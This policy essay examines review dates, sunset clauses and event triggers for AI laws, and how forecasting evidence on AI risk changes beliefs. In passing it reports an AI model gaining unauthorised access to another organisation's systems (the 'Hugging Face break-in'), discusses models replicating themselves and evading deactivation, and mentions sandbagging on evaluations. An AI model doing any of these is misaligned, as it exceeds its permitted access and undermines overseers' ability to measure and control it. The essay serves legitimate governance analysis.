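Congress has extended this "temporary" programme four times and reduced the government's share of losses along the way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. The 2007 renewal also expanded the programme to cover attacks by Americans. One senator told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2019 that each renewal aimed to build on existing data and have private insurers absorb more of the risk. For example, the 2015 renewal raised the total losses needed to trigger payments from $100 million to $200 million in yearly steps. It also added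 an information-generating rule that requires insurers to give the Treasury data on their terrorism coverage every year.

Evidence therefore changed the terms, but it hasn't shown whether the market could do without the programme. The government has never certified an attack under the act, so nobody has seen how the payments would work. The programme lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, too short a time to show how insurers would behave without it. On September 28, 2026, the Senate voted without opposition to extend the programme from the end of 2027 to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had already passed its own extension, but the two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

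The programme also fits poorly with Gersen's theory that repeated votes make lobbyists more honest. In 2001 insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure, unlike natural disasters. They didn't stress that some of them had spent years asking for similar federal help with earthquakes and hurricanes. Gersen admits that the prospect of a second vote should have discouraged this omission but apparently didn't.

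### Review dates in AI laws

California's SB 53 has no expiry date. Its main review, the Department of Technology's yearly advice, covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition excluded the Hugging Face break-in. The department could still raise the problem, but the law doesn't require it to. New York's financial regulator proposes changes to that state's law each year and can also write rules in between.

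The EU's AI Act has no expiry date either. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, and to evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Without waiting for these reviews, the Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold above which the law presumes a model to be among the most powerful, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. This power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states oppose the renewal.

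Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers be able to change the metric a threshold uses as well as its value. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with much less computing power, lowering a compute threshold to cover them could also bring in hundreds of harmless models. The EU lets the Commission add other benchmarks and indicators. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the metric.

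Federal proposals rely more on end dates. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Other proposals would restrict state laws for a limited time. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The House draft that Roll Call described in 2026 would override state laws for three years.

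An expiry date on such a ban gives companies that want a single national standard a reason to help write a permanent federal law, because the states regain their powers if Congress does nothing. But if the ban blocked state reporting rules without replacing them, Congress would reach the deadline with less evidence than it would otherwise have had.

All these intervals are long compared with the pace of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues measure the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. The table shows how much that length would grow between reviews if it doubled every seven months or every four months.

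| Law or proposal | Interval | Growth at seven months | Growth at four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, yearly advice | 1 year | 3 times | 8 times |
| House draft, ban on state laws | 3 years | 35 times | About 500 times |
| EU AI Act, full evaluation | 4 years | About 115 times | About 4,100 times |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, federal testing | 7 years | About 4,100 times | About 2 million times |

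The larger figures aren't forecasts, since the trend may not last that long, and longer tasks don't translate directly into more danger. But even a yearly review can miss a great deal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. A yearly report written in March would have been badly out of date by November, four months before the next one was due.

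It makes sense to let an agency update technical details often while the legislature reviews the law's aims every two or three years. Full legislative reviews every few months aren't realistic, because committees need time to hear witnesses and companies need time to comply with one version of a law before the next arrives. Frequent votes on thin evidence could also entrench bad policies, and Ziosi warns that acting too early carries the same risk.

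### Review after an event

A law can also require a review after an important event. If such events occur at random times, the average delay before the next scheduled review is six months when reviews are yearly and two years when they are held every four years. A rule that required a review within 90 days of the event would shorten the delay in both cases.

Aviation already works roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes. Congress made it fully independent in a law that took effect in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer and the government of resisting the board's advice. The board can't change rules itself, but the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days. By 2010 the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations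 across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of them, according to figures that McCray and colleagues cite.

California's SB 53 has no such mechanism. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, but nothing in it required anyone to reconsider it. The legislature could require a review whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and the incident turns out not to be reportable. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that seems to pose a serious risk, and the office may then investigate the model, but this process doesn't review the law itself.

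If a law expires or comes up for review when a condition is met, that condition has to be precise. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) sorts laws that expire on a condition mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. Companies can't plan around a law that changes "when AI becomes dangerous." A test score is clearer, but it depends on how the test is set up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 70.3% in the standard one, so a law requiring a review at 90% would have triggered it only under the first. A developer could also avoid the review by holding back effort on the test, so a government evaluator should run it.

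A law can also schedule a review according to how many people have used a product. The 2007 drug law required the FDA to analyse reported side effects 18 months after it approved a drug or once 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. The second condition ensured that there was enough experience to learn from. By the rule of three, 10,000 patients would probably reveal a side effect that affects more than about one in 3,300, provided that someone reported it. Congress replaced the requirement with more frequent screening in 2016. For AI, a legislature would do better to choose whichever came first, because a model can reach millions of people in its first week.

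Because the first accident could be a catastrophe, triggers for frontier AI should include near misses and dangerous abilities found in testing. Ranchordás has proposed "sunrise clauses", which set legal limits such as safety measures in advance for risky technologies still in development. A legislature could combine the two by writing a security rule now that takes effect when a government test shows that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The rule would still need a fixed review date, in case the test stopped measuring the right thing and the rule never took effect.

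## Whether new evidence settles disagreements about frontier risk

Lawmakers who have good incident reports and test results at a review date may still disagree about what to do, because they began with very different estimates of the danger. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed in this way about AI and asked them to look for evidence that would change their minds.

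### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. The team published a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

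Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and the other two were subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated online and met an opponent on a video call every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

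The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants in adversarial collaborations were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

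Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. The sceptics thought that extinction by 2100 would require many unlikely steps and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right. They also expected AI to change the world too much for history to be a good guide.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to. Another thought this was probably right, but still took the result as a strong sign that the case for extinction risk is weak, because it had not persuaded superforecasters, who have good records of prediction. However, those records come mostly from political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has shown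 that the skill extends to predictions about 2100.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the median sceptic saw a 30% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their dispute was therefore about how fast AI would change the world, which evidence from the next few years could in principle address.

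### A question that would narrow the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's estimate of the risk. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

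Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. Their "value of information" is how much an answer would be expected to change one person's belief, whereas in decision theory the term means the improvement in a decision. Their "value of discrimination" is how much an answer would be expected to narrow the gap between two people's beliefs.

The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The report illustrates the measure with the middle pair of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, using the aliases Blake and Yael.

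| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change his mind. Their views would move closer only if evaluators found no such abilities.

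To get an expected gap, the researchers combined the pair's two forecasts of the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 22%:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than the current gap. The report gives the reduction as 1.2 points, or roughly 5%, which is slightly more than its printed figures imply. Either way, seven years of evidence on the best available question would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

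Yael's own forecasts imply no narrowing. They give Yael's estimate a 31.5% chance of rising to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of falling to 19.4%, for an average of 22.9%, which is where Yael started. The same holds for anyone with consistent beliefs, because a person who expected the evidence to be reassuring on balance would already be less worried. The expected narrowing comes from including Blake's forecast, since Blake thinks evaluators are less likely to find the abilities and so expects the evidence to reassure Yael.

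### The two groups' cruxes

The two groups found different questions most informative. The researchers compared the value of answering each question with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030, which had about 1.2% of that value. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates. That question had 2.4% of the value of certainty for the median concerned participant and none for the median sceptic.

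Each group would thus learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. This is reasonable if they expect those people to change their minds only for good reasons, but it makes the dispute hard to settle with evidence that convinces only one side's experts. The groups also differed in their other leading cruxes. Sceptics wanted to know whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way and whether AI systems had been caught seeking power, while the concerned group asked more about whether researchers had solved alignment.

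Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group. One was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment. Participants evidently didn't think the existence of such a rule would reveal much about the danger, although they cared what evaluators might find.

The study was small, and it recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so its medians don't represent experts or the public. Many of the rankings could be due to chance. The forecasts were also unstable. When asked for a quick estimate, the concerned group put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two mass-casualty events of increasing size by 2030. In a longer exercise on a similar question, they put it at 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Individual answers in that exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

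People also predicted their own reactions poorly. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some revised those estimates within weeks because policymakers were paying attention. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so the 5% figure doesn't measure the combined effect of several surprising results.

### What repeated tests would do

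Simple arithmetic can fill part of that gap. Take the test from the earlier example, which raises an alarm 60% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning that it is six times as probable under high risk as under low risk. A quiet result has a ratio of 40% to 90%, or about 0.44. To update a belief, convert it to odds and multiply:

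new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.12% chance that the risk is high and a worried person gives 20%. One alarm multiplies each person's odds by 6. The worried person's odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The sceptic's probability rises to only 0.7%.

| Results | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
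| One alarm | 0.7% | 60% | 59 points |
| Two alarms | 4.1% | 90% | 86 points |
| Three alarms | 21% | 98% | 78 points |
| One quiet result | 0.05% | 10% | 10 points |
| Two quiet results | 0.02% | 4.7% | 4.7 points |

Both people multiply their odds by the same number each time, so neither is being stubborn, and the worried person's odds remain about 200 times the sceptic's in every row. The gap in percentage points triples after one alarm only because multiplying the odds by six adds many more points at 20% than at 0.12%. In polls taken before and after the alarm, the wider gap would look like polarisation.

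The sceptic and the worried person can agree on a policy without agreeing on an estimate of the risk. With the earlier example's 5% threshold for a strict rule, the sceptic switches to the strict rule after three straight alarms, and the worried person switches to the lax rule after two quiet results. In the other rows, they still want different rules.

Real results would be mixed, but testing could continue until both people were on the same side of the threshold. This would take about three tests on average if the risk is low, and about five if it is high, because the sceptic's estimate has further to move. Regulators could run that many, so evidence could settle the policy dispute fairly quickly. This assumes that the tests are independent and that both people agree on how accurate they are.

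### Reading the same result differently

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, examined whether people come to agree when they are unsure how to interpret the evidence. If everyone knows how often a test raises an alarm under each hypothesis, they will agree after enough results, as long as nobody starts out certain. But if people are uncertain about those rates and their uncertainty differs even slightly, they may still disagree substantially after an unlimited number of results, because the data show how often alarms occur but not how often a harmless model would have set them off. Whether the disagreement lasts depends on the exact shape of each person's uncertainty about the rates.

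An extreme case shows how this can happen. Evaluators run 20 tests on a model, and seven raise an alarm, a rate of 35%. The worried person believes that dangerous models raise an alarm in 35% of tests and harmless ones in 5%. The sceptic believes that evaluators push models so hard that even harmless ones raise an alarm in 35% of tests, while dangerous ones would do so in 80%. The result is exactly what the worried person expects from a dangerous model and what the sceptic expects from a harmless one. By the same formula, the worried person's probability that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to more than 99.9%, while the sceptic's falls from 0.12% to less than one in ten million. Further tests with the same alarm rate would make both even surer.

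Rosenberg and colleagues found milder versions of this disagreement among their participants. If evaluators discovered that models could replicate themselves and avoid deactivation, some concerned participants would become more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. One would become a bit less worried, because evaluators who could reveal such behaviour by 2030 would be doing their job well. A sceptic pointed out that a model might barely have these abilities and never use them to hurt anyone.

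One remedy is to measure the alarm rates directly by running a test on models whose properties researchers already know. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it had some models trained to hide their abilities. If the harmless models in the trial raised an alarm 5% of the time, the sceptic in the example would have to explain why harmless models outside it would do so seven times as often. This works less well for the most advanced models, which may behave unlike any that researchers have built for such trials.

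*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities of doom. It recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it. One person may say 5% after seeing a lot of reassuring evidence, while another may have almost no evidence and say 5% because it feels about right. One new test should usually change the second person's estimate much more, so a legislature that records only the 5% can't plan its tests well.

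### What changed minds in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in in July was the sort of real event that sceptics in the 2023 study had said would persuade them more than theory. It didn't clearly answer the study's best crux, however, because that question was whether models could replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

The break-in changed some views on policy, most visibly at OpenAI, which asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. The break-in's effect on estimates of danger is harder to determine. *Dozens of current, former officials* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a September survey in which dozens of people put the risk of humanity losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents have served in the US Defense Department or still do. A single survey can't show whether these officials would have given a lower figure in June.

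Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive barely moved at first. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario of rapid progress, revises its forecasts several times a year. A month after the break-in, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They were tracking how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns. A security failure provides little evidence about either, so someone could reasonably have become more worried about controlling AI without changing their forecast of when it would arrive.

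The large revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports METR's finding that the combined score of Anthropic's models on a set of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed that this was very uncertain.

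Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now all expect that AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

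Other forecasters had also changed their predictions. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* after new models completed longer programming tasks than they had expected. A researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research gave similar reasons in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also changed its forecast date.

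| Source | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Redwood Research | Chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Even odds before 2029, from the most bullish author | Likely in 2027, from all authors |
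| Croxton, on Sentinel | Arrival of superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |

These people changed their minds in response to measurements, which is encouraging for anyone who wants rules to generate evidence. METR's study also shows how much an outside evaluator can learn with access to a company's records, but Anthropic granted that access without a law requiring it. The public version of the report omits the detailed evidence for one of its main conclusions, that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, so readers who distrust METR or Anthropic can't check that conclusion.

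Most of the forecasters who revised their forecasts already expected rapid progress, and they don't always revise them in the same direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their numerical measures was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a wider group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the panel estimated when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that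 it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The two kinds of forecaster gave almost the same date, which was decades later than the AI Futures Project's dates for similar milestones. The panel answered in April and May, before the break-in and METR's report, so its later surveys will be a better test of whether those events changed the views of people who weren't already alarmed. The wording of those surveys will matter, because the institute had to correct its account of one earlier question after a reader noticed that it had confused panellists' own forecasts with their predictions of what other experts would conclude (discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

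Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This weakens one of the sceptics' reasons for expecting no catastrophe by 2100, that major changes take a long time, but doesn't affect their argument that killing everyone is hard.

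### Timing, danger and policy

Someone who accepts the new dates must still judge whether such AI would be dangerous and what governments should do about it. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make automated researchers reliably pursue the goals people intend, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed supports their dates, but it is not evidence that the resulting systems would have bad goals. A reader could accept that AI will automate research in 2027 and still expect safety methods to improve just as quickly. Another could think the danger is great but oppose a pause because other countries would keep developing AI.

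Even on the first of these judgements, people can agree on a measurement and disagree about what it implies. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how society would change after various hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research. METR ran this pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagreed so much about what such results would mean. Some think automated research would transform the economy, while others expect a much smaller effect.

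Information-generating rules are more useful for some of these disputes than for others. Developers' records can provide a lot of evidence about timing, while tests and incident reports give partial evidence about danger. No report can determine how much delay a society should accept to avoid a given risk, because that also depends on what people value.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the risk

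People often agree on what to do for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed seeking such agreements in AI policy so that people worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could cooperate.

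The same can happen with probabilities. In the earlier example, a wrong lax rule causes a loss of 200 if the risk is high, so the sceptic expects a loss of 0.24 and the worried person expects 40. Suppose a reporting law would prevent a tenth of that loss. It is then worth 0.024 to the sceptic and 4 to the worried person. Both should support the law if it costs 0.01, but only the worried person should if it costs 1. Agreement of this kind is therefore easiest on rules that cost little, such as transparency laws, which both the Carnegie Endowment's researchers and the free-market American Enterprise Institute have welcomed.

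The two people can also agree on a costly rule if both think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If wrongly choosing the lax rule would cost 20,000, the sceptic's expected loss from that rule rises to 24, more than the strict rule's cost of 10. Some sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned this way. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another said governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

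However, people who agree to collect information may still disagree about how to respond to it. A sceptic and a worried person can both vote for safety tests, each expecting to be proved right. If one test then raises an alarm, the worried person will want a strict rule, while the sceptic will think it is probably a false alarm. They will be back in their original dispute, and a product launch will be on hold until it is resolved.

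### Commitments made in advance

The sceptic and the worried person could avoid that dispute by agreeing before any testing which results would trigger which rule. Both should accept a law that imposes the strict rule after three straight alarms and keeps the lax one after two quiet results, since each would want those rules after those results anyway. The sceptic puts the chance of three alarms in a row at about one in 800, so the promise to accept the strict rule seems unlikely to matter. The worried person thinks there is a 68% chance that the first two results will be quiet, and accepts the lax rule in that case because the remaining risk would be below the threshold.

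An advance commitment also gives an agency a stronger reason to run the test. The SEC lost in court over its pilot test of exchange fees partly because it hadn't committed to act on the results.

Drawing on METR's pilot, a legislature could draft a commitment by first describing several possible test results to people on each side and asking what they would conclude from each. If no result would change a group's preferred policy, the test can't settle the dispute for that group. Because participants in the 2023 study predicted their own reactions poorly, the law should specify what the government will do rather than what anyone should believe.

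The greatest doubt is whether the parties will keep their promises. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing work on more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision when it organised a public statement against the company in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

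Anthropic's defence was that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. This may well be true, but it was foreseeable in 2023. A company's promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is likely to be when rivals are close behind and the reasons for breaking the promise look strongest. Anyone who accepted the promise instead of regulation therefore gave up a law in return for a policy that the company could rewrite.

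A commitment is more likely to hold if it binds all the leading developers at once, because then none of them falls behind the others by keeping it. A statute can do this within one country, and an independent evaluator can decide whether a result meets the condition. A legislature can still repeal the statute, but it has to vote publicly to do so, whereas a company can revise its policy on its own.

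Smaller steps are also easier to stick to than a single large one. After one alarm, the law could require only that an outside team repeat the test while the developer limits the model's access to the internet. A second alarm could delay release for a month, and only a third would bring in the strict rule. The sceptic would risk little at the start, and the worried person would get some protection after the first alarm, when the two disagree most about what the alarm means.
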